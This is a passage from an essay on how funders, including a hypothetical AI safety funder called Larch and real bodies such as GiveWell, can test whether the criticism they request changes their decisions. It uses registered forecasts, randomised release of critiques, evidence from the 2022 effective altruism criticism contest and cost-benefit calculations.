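| Interpretability gets under 30% of the year's new grants | 20% | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Larch declines to renew its largest interpretability grant | 10% | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Larch requires grantees to compare their methods with a simple alternative | 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
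| At least $2 million goes to a kind of work the plan does not mention | 10% | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The last event is included because the most valuable critique may be one that nobody foresaw. Commenters on Beckstead's announcement raised this problem. One listed arguments that should have mattered to the Future Fund but seemed to fall outside its questions, such as the argument that AI risk is real but grants can do little about it. Larch can't describe an unforeseen critique in advance, but it can estimate how often one will redirect its money. It can also still act on a critique that its record doesn't describe.

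The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04) ÷ 4 = 0.11

A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Larch did well, but partly by luck. Even if all four of its probabilities had been exactly right, its score would have averaged about 0.21 over many repetitions, because an event with a 40 percent chance may or may not happen.

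The forecasts that assumed no reviews score 0.18 against the same events. Their worse score is only weak evidence that the reviews made a difference. If the events are independent, the combination that occurred had a 20 percent chance under the forecasts with reviews and a 13 percent chance under those without. Someone who thought it equally likely that the reviews had the expected effect or no effect should now put the probability of the expected effect at about 61 percent. That figure assumes Larch correctly judged what would happen without reviews. If an influential paper on simple alternatives came out that summer, Larch might have added its new requirement anyway.

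Baselines can be very uncertain. When GiveWell asked experts, superforecasters and others how much US spending on health aid would fall over the next few years, they predicted cuts of about 50 percent, with ranges from 15 to 90 percent. GiveWell put little weight on any specific figure. If Larch's baseline were that uncertain, almost any change in its budget could have happened without the reviews.

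A funder also controls many of the events it forecasts. If Larch had given each event a 5 percent chance and then changed nothing, it would have scored 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. Rewarding staff for a low score would therefore encourage them to ignore the reviews. Even without a reward, they may not want to contradict a public forecast. Larch could reduce that pressure by stating that the numbers are forecasts, not promises, and by asking outsiders to forecast the same events. GiveWell's researchers forecast its own funding decisions as well as the results of programmes, and GiveWell (2024) has similarly put some of its predictions on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

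Critics may try to exploit a published threshold, particularly if it determines a prize. One commenter on the Future Fund's contest pointed out that an entrant with evidence on both sides had a reason to submit only the evidence that pushed towards a threshold, and proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as the full shift, because it affects about a tenth as many decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much. By that reasoning, proportional payments would overpay for small shifts.

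Larch avoids most of this problem because it pays its reviewers a fixed fee. It could also give the auditor a dated copy of the thresholds and publish them only after the reviews arrive. OpenAI's "internal pre-registered thresholds" lacked this check, since METR reported no outsider who held a copy and could later confirm them.

### Forecasts of research results

Social scientists have more experience with registered predictions than funders do. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argued that researchers should routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. Readers could then see how far the results differed from what experts had expected. A finding of no effect would also be more interesting if experts had predicted a large one, so journals might be more willing to publish it. Over time, researchers could learn whose forecasts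 to trust and use those forecasts to decide what to test.

The three economists built the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post surveys about studies whose results are not yet public. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to use it once the journal has accepted their study design, before outcome data are available. The Sloan and Russell Sage foundations arranged for new grantees to receive invitations to post surveys. A commissioning organisation could post a similar survey about its own contest.

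*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters on average overestimated treatment effects, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. If funders also overestimate effects, Larch's forecast that its reviews would raise the chance of a new requirement from 20 to 60 percent is probably too high.

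People who commission evaluations have been slow to adopt the practice. In a comment on DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt's article, the evaluator Rick Davies wrote that he had argued for years that evaluators should first ask clients to predict the findings, but could not think of a case where he had succeeded. Another reader, Marc Winokur, described a child welfare trial in which decision-makers had expected no harm to children's safety, while other interested groups had expected some. The trial found no difference in safety, and Winokur thought the earlier predictions had made people more willing to accept its results.

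Larch could use the same method to forecast what its reviewers will say. If it wrote down a 90 percent chance that reviewers would complain about missing comparisons with simple methods, it could credibly claim later that it already knew this. If it had put the chance at 10 percent, readers could reasonably conclude that the reviewers had told it something new.

Forecasts can also help a funder choose what to have reviewed. Vivalt explains in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (The Conversation) that a study is unlikely to improve a decision if people are already fairly sure what it will find, or if the option it tests is unlikely to be the best one. Larch should therefore commission reviews of programmes that it is uncertain about and that are close to losing their funding.

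### Experiments on whether evidence changes decisions

To estimate how much effect a critique will have, a funder can start from experiments with other decision-makers. In the best one, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Several randomised trials had found that these letters, which are cheap to send, increase tax payments.

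Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7 percent did. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending raised the share of municipalities sending reminders by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, despite a sample of 1,465 municipalities.

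About three-quarters of the municipalities that attended and later sent reminders would probably have sent them anyway. An organiser who counted them all would have overstated the session's effect about fourfold. The invitation alone had a smaller effect, about four points, because most of the invited mayors did not attend. A requested critique that the grant team never reads is like an invitation to a mayor who did not attend.

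The session may have worked by drawing attention to the letters rather than by presenting evidence about them. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a plain recommendation would have worked as well. But they found that, over a year later, the session had made beliefs about the letters more accurate among mayors and also among tax officials, most of whom had presumably not attended.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 764 municipal officials to estimate the effect of a programme for young children, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's figure, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials resisted bad news more than good. Vivalt, by contrast, reports in The Conversation that she and Aidan Coville found policymakers more receptive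 to good news. The disagreement matters because most requested criticism is bad news for whoever runs the programme.

The study of US cities by DellaVigna and colleagues is weaker evidence about causes, because the researchers did not randomise which cities learned the results or what those results were. It is still useful because they asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of behavioural-science teams, to forecast the findings before publication.

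| Adoption of the tested change | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 trials | 32% | 27% |
| Third of trials with the smallest effects | 13% | 17% |
| Third of trials with the largest effects | 49% | 38% |
| Gap between trials that altered an existing communication and trials of a new one | 11 points | 55 points |

Cities kept 14 of the 21 changes to communications they already sent, but only 6 of the 52 new communications. Many forecasters had named organisational inertia when asked why cities might not adopt a change. If they had not also given numerical forecasts, they could have said afterwards that they had expected this result. Their forecasts show that they had the right idea but underestimated the gap by a factor of five.

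DellaVigna and colleagues also surveyed city employees, who said it would help them most in adopting successful changes if decision-makers gave those changes higher priority. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. A funder in the same position might therefore gain more by making a senior person responsible for answering its critics than by commissioning another review.

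### Releasing critiques at random

A funder could choose at random when each grant team sees its critique, rather than which projects to review. Suppose it commissions a critique of each of its eight teams' programmes. It gives four teams, chosen at random, their critiques before the annual budget round, and the other four theirs afterwards. Both groups see the same news about AI in the meantime. The funder can then compare how far each group departed from the budgets it had registered.

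Having few teams limits this comparison. Eight teams can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If all four teams with critiques changed their budgets more than any of the others, chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time. Six teams can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, which raises the figure to 10 percent. A funder with six teams therefore could not reach the usual 5 percent standard from the ranking of its teams, however strong the effect.

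Counting individual grants instead of teams adds less statistical power than one might expect from the larger count. Suppose the eight teams make 25 decisions each, and decisions within a team have a modest correlation of 0.1. The 200 decisions then carry about as much information as 59 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1)). If teams would have changed 32 percent of their planned grants anyway, the critiques would have to raise that figure to about 66 percent for the funder to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect.

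An effect of ten percentage points, like the one in Brazil, is as hard to detect here as in a trial of whole projects. If only 38 percent of the decision-makers read their critiques, the funder would need about 2,400 independent decisions in each group to detect it. No AI safety funder makes that many grants in a year.

With only a few teams, the funder would learn more by staggering the release of the critiques. It gives one team its critique each month, in random order, and compares the decisions that follow with the team's earlier decisions and with those of teams still waiting. This works only if teams decide on grants throughout the year and do not discuss the critiques with one another. The second condition is hard to meet in a small organisation.

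Randomising suggestions may be more practical than randomising teams. GiveWell's contest produced 100 separate suggestions. A funder with a similar number could have an outsider read the entries, pass on 50 suggestions at random and hold back the other 50 for six months. The share of the withheld changes that the funder made anyway would directly estimate what it would have done without the critics. If the suggestions are roughly independent and the funder would have made 10 percent of the changes unprompted, 50 suggestions in each group would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 32 percent among those passed on.

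The outsider should pass on any serious error at once and leave it out of the comparison, since delay could do the funder or its grantees more harm than the experiment does good. Entrants would also have to send their work privately and agree not to publish it during the six months. The method suits small corrections better than a critique of a whole agenda, which a funder can't split into 50 independent parts. Outsiders judging the effect of such a critique would still have to rely mainly on the funder's earlier predictions and the records of how it reached its decision.

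## What it means when nothing appears to change

A year after an organisation asks for criticism, outsiders may find the same budget, staff and projects as before. This can have several explanations, some of which reflect well on the organisation.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The criticism was wrong | A detailed reply that the critic or other outsiders accept | A later correction along the lines the critic proposed |
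| The organisation had already taken it into account | A dated document from before the critique | No mention of the point until the critic raised it |
| Decision-makers never read it | No reply, or a reply that ignores its content | A reply that deals with specific points |
| They accepted it, but it was too small to matter | A revised estimate that stays on the same side of the threshold | A decision that was already close |
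| It will have an influence later | A dated forecast, or a later decision that cites it | A later decision with a better explanation |
| The organisation wanted criticism only for show (symbolic use) | Nobody with authority had to respond | A costly change after an earlier request |

The explanations can overlap, since an organisation that wants criticism for show has little reason to read it. They are easier to tell apart when the organisation publishes its reasons. Outsiders learned only from GiveWell's own disclosures that it had already corrected its malaria calculation and that it expected its contest to leave its list of recommended charities unchanged.

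Showing that nobody read a critique is harder. One entrant in the 2022 Effective Altruism Criticism and Red Teaming Contest suspected that nobody had read their entry, because it had pointed out two typos on a website and only one had since disappeared. That is weak evidence, because a judge could have read the entry without telling whoever ran the website. The organisers reported that at least two judges voted on every entry, but most of the judges were not the people who would have to act on the criticism. Vaintrob and colleagues had invited entrants to name one to three people who most needed to read their critique, and promised to send it to those people where possible. Outsiders could have learned much more from a list of who received each entry and who replied than they can from the votes.

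### The 2022 criticism contest

The contest drew 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. The organisers announced it on 1 June and named the winners on 1 October, according to the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022). None of the winners received the extra $100,000 offered for work likely to cause a major change of course, so the judges apparently did not expect any entry to cause one. The pair of essays that won the most money criticised GiveWell's models, but the organisers wrote that it was unclear whether GiveWell's recommendations should change.

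One judge read 170 entries and found dozens of new points, but reported that most people made the same points, some of which critics had been making since about 2011. The judge suggested that the movement might be ignoring its critics, that critics might not be reading earlier debates, or that people might keep rediscovering the same few natural objections. The second explanation had some support, because almost all the academic papers among the entries addressed an outdated version of the movement, from before it put so much weight on the long-term future.

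The judge said that a public "EA Bug Tracker" was coming, to help distinguish these possibilities and keep track of valid criticisms. It does not seem to have got much further than a teaser. In September 2024, a forum user asked in *Consolidation of EA criticism* whether anyone had collected the main critiques, and someone replied by pointing to the forum's tag for criticism. A later count found 490 posts under that tag, but it doesn't show which criticisms are valid or what anyone did about them.

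A tracker would need the date each point first appeared, the best reply to it, and any action that followed. A point that the movement accepted in 2011 and never acted on would be evidence of unresponsiveness. If new critics never mention a good reply from 2013, they probably haven't read it.

### What followed the contest

Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that they were interested in meeting winners to discuss how to turn their work into concrete changes. There seems to be no public account of what came of this. The best arrangement for follow-up covered only one entry, a private one that its author had shared directly with the organisation it criticised. The contest organisers encouraged the author to report within 12 months how the organisation had dealt with the criticism, or to publish the entry if the organisation had not addressed its main claims. They could easily have asked every winner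 for such a report.

The clearest documented change came from the Happier Lives Institute's deworming critique, which won $1,000, the smallest prize. GiveWell had publicly accepted the critique's main point before the judges announced any awards, so the prize did not cause the change. Prize size is also a poor measure of how far an entry changed anyone's mind. An essay on how the movement recruits people narrowly missed a prize, though one reader called it more persuasive than any other post on the subject.

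Another entry, which argued that the movement should take aesthetics seriously, changed a judge's mind without changing what the judge would fund. The judge, who had considered this a shallow complaint, promised never to call it frivolous again but added, "I still don't want to allocate much money to this."

The judge also argued that fundamental criticism works slowly. A reader may reject it at first, then notice the problem a little more often, and after about three years hold quite different views without remembering the essay that prompted the change. This is plausible but hard to test because, if it is true, the critique leaves no trace. In *tyleralterman's Shortform*, Alterman asked which critiques had led to large and tangible changes in the movement. One person suggested a debate between leftists and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, a few years before the movement turned towards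 the long-term future, but admitted having no proof that the debate mattered.

Judges could make such claims testable by recording forecasts. The judge did this for one entry, a paper on risk and human extinction, and gave it a 10 percent chance of persuading them later. If a well-calibrated judge gave all 31 winners the same chance, about three should eventually change the judge's mind. The organisers could have asked in 2025 how many had done so. They would also have needed to ask whether the judge had come to agree with essays they had not read, because three years of news could have produced the same changes.

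### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the call for entries invited attacks on effective altruism's tactics but took the movement's basic assumptions for granted. The essay lists 21 of these assumptions, including utilitarianism, an emphasis on what people can measure, and the belief that people owe a great deal to the future.

Much of the argument concerns the judging criteria. Vaintrob and colleagues wanted to reward entries for changing the judges' minds about something important, but they also listed seven qualities for judges to look for, such as being constructive. Mowshowitz thought judges should consider only whether an entry had changed their minds, because also looking for constructive entries could discourage someone who has found a serious problem but has no solution. The call did say that it was fine just to point out a problem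 and that entries need not meet every criterion, but Mowshowitz complained that readers would take a different message from the wording as a whole.

The results give this objection some support. By one forum user's count, only four of the 31 winning essays criticised effective altruism itself. One judge, who described holding minority views within the movement, thought well-informed critiques from the political left were missing. But two of those four essays won $5,000 each, and one of the top prizes went to an essay proposing a different approach to population ethics. Mowshowitz's essay won $1,000, which he later said "in a sense" proved its point. Winning nothing would have supported his argument at least as well, so the prize is poor evidence either way. He also came to regard the essay as "largely a failed experiment" that had not changed minds.

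A reader replied that events had vindicated the essay. The contest's prize money came through the Future Fund, and one entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, warned about relying on donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. That entry won no prize, and FTX filed for bankruptcy about six weeks after the organisers named the winners.

This is weaker evidence of a failure than it looks, because the entry did not predict fraud, and with 341 entries on many subjects, at least one was likely to seem farsighted after almost any disaster. Still, the lack of apparent change is unusually easy to interpret in this case. A judge had read the entry and publicly listed it among those worth highlighting, as an important risk, so it had not gone unread or been dismissed as wrong, but the contest gave nobody the job of acting on it.

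A group of critics within the movement made a similar objection in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. They distinguished "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a programme 12 percent higher, from "deep" ones, which challenge powerful figures or imply that people have wasted years of work. They argued that many people keep deep critiques to themselves because they depend on a few closely connected funders. They said that whoever wrote the conflict-of-interest entry used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career.

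If these critics are right, an organisation that keeps its basic assumptions after a contest cannot claim that they have survived a serious test. The effects of shallow critiques are also much easier to trace. GiveWell's changelog can record a 10 percent cut to an estimate, but it has no obvious place for a growing doubt about whether GiveWell should rely on such estimates.

### The dispute over whether criticism matters

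The forum claim that almost no criticism had clearly mattered came from a user called calebp, who gave the example of getting someone to improve a project significantly. He or she also thought that public criticism discouraged people from starting projects, and that few projects could do much harm. Other users offered counterexamples:

- Epoch, a research organisation, made changes after criticism over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI.
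- GiveWell expected critiques to change some of its estimates and funding recommendations.
- The Happier Lives Institute, itself a critic of GiveWell, described ways it had changed in response to its own critics.
- Criticism of StrongMinds, a mental health charity, may have led donors to give elsewhere.

calebp partly retreated. The examples had been a "positive update", but calebp still thought that few criticisms had clearly mattered, and suggested a narrower claim: only a very small fraction of critical forum posts have clear benefits. calebp also explained that the original claim was mostly about public criticism of projects with fewer than ten full-time staff. That excludes GiveWell, which supplied some of the best-documented counterexamples. Most of the examples also involved criticism that nobody had requested, so they are poor evidence about contests.

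One commenter accepted that public criticism rarely changes an organisation's direction, but thought this was mainly because people who can change it do so in private. If so, a contest mostly collects the criticism left over after well-placed critics have given theirs privately, and a lack of change afterwards is little evidence of how the organisation responds to criticism in general. The explanation is plausible, and the Google document comments that Marks mentioned are an example of private criticism. But an organisation that ignores everyone could give the same explanation. An organisation could support the claim by publishing the number of changes that private advisers had prompted, even without naming the advisers.

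Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, pointed out that calebp had moved between three claims: that criticism matters, that it clearly matters, and that it leads someone to improve a project significantly. calebp considered this nitpicking, but the distinction decides the answer even for a single, well-documented case:

| What counts as mattering | Did the deworming critique matter? |
|---|---|
| The organisation revised an estimate | Yes, GiveWell cut its deworming estimates by 10 to 12 percent |
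| A funding decision changed | Possibly in Lagos, though GiveWell named no grant |
| The organisation changed direction | No |
| Other organisations became more careful | Nobody appears to have measured this |

Criticism may deter exaggeration even when nothing appears to change. A commenter argued that charities are less likely to exaggerate their results if they expect someone to check. If this deterrence worked, critics would find fewer exaggerations to correct, which would look like a null result.

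Criticism can also be useful when it turns out to be wrong. Will Howard, another participant, gave the example of the animal charity Sinergia, which answered most of the accusations from a group called VettedCauses. Howard had no previous opinion of Sinergia and came away with a mildly favourable one.

calebp's narrower claim is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether contests are worthwhile. If one entry out of 341 improves an important decision, 99.7 percent of the entries have failed and the contest may still have succeeded.

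### When a low rate of change is worth the cost

Suppose a funder is about to spend $20 million, and a critique has a 5 percent chance of causing a change that makes the money do 10 percent more good. That improvement would be worth as much as another $2 million of spending, so the critique's expected value is:

0.05 × 0.10 × $20 million = $100,000

The funder should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for the critique, even though there is a 95 percent chance that nothing will change. The other 5 percent must exclude changes the funder would have made anyway. If the funder would have made half of the changes counted in that 5 percent without the critique, its value falls to $50,000.

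The deworming critique suggests that gains of this size are realistic. The low end of GiveWell's estimate of the money affected was $2 million. Moving that amount from programmes 8.9 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to programmes 10 times as cost-effective would have been worth about $250,000, twice the prize money of the whole 2022 contest.

A contest costs more than its prizes, however. The 2022 judges cast nearly 800 votes. If each vote took half an hour and the judges' time was worth $100 an hour, judging added $40,000 to the $120,000 in prizes. To break even, the contest would need an 8 percent chance of improving a $20 million decision by a tenth, or a 0.8 percent chance of doing the same for a $200 million decision.

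Entrants' time may be the largest cost. If the average entry took 20 hours and that time was worth $50 an hour, the 341 entries cost $341,000. A calculation for the movement as a whole should count this time instead of the prizes, which only transfer money from one person to another. Adding the judges' time brings the total to $381,000 and raises the necessary chance of changing a $20 million decision to 19 percent. A funder with one such decision would probably do better to pay two or three well-chosen reviewers.

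A few failures are only weak evidence that requesting criticism doesn't work. If each request has a 5 percent chance of changing a research agenda or funding priority, ten requests will all fail about 60 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the chance was equally likely to be 5 percent or zero should, after ten failures, still think there is a 37 percent probability that it is 5 percent.

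A funder could use the same reasoning to defend a useless contest indefinitely. Outsiders should ask the funder to state the chance of success beforehand, and check the steps that ought to succeed much more often, such as getting critiques read. If the people who control the $20 million read only one critique in ten, a 5 percent chance that any given critique will improve the decision is hard to believe, because half of the critiques they read would have to improve it.

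### Pressure to show a change

If donors judge an organisation by how much it changes after criticism, it has a reason to make changes that do no good, such as adding a caveat to a web page or renaming a programme. It may also accept criticism that is wrong. A participant in calebp's discussion had seen many situations where rejecting a criticism would have been damaging and it was tempting to thank the critic and change course "whether or not it was right". The participant was unsure whether they had been more biased towards accepting bad criticism or rejecting good criticism.

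Mistaken changes can cancel out the benefit of good ones. If pressure to look responsive adds a 3 percent chance of a change that makes the $20 million do 10 percent less good, the average loss is $60,000, which reduces the critique's value from $100,000 to $40,000. If the chance is 5 percent, the critique's value falls to zero, even before subtracting the critic's fee.

GiveWell could have made a mistake over deworming by immediately accepting the 60 percent cut that its critics first proposed. Doing so would have looked responsive, but the critics later gave up that figure.

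Vaintrob and colleagues tried to avoid a similar pressure on critics. They were willing to award prizes to people who checked a claim and found it correct, so entrants had less reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz objected that this would reward effort, or a reassuring story, when the purpose was to change minds. The organisers' rule seems better for getting honest assessments, but it means the number of prizes does not measure change.

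Organisations need a similar incentive to reject bad criticism openly. Donors could give as much credit for a well-argued rejection as for a correction, and ask an independent reviewer to examine a random sample of both. If the reviewer found that 8 of 20 changes were mistakes but only 2 of 20 rejections were, the organisation would probably be giving in too easily.
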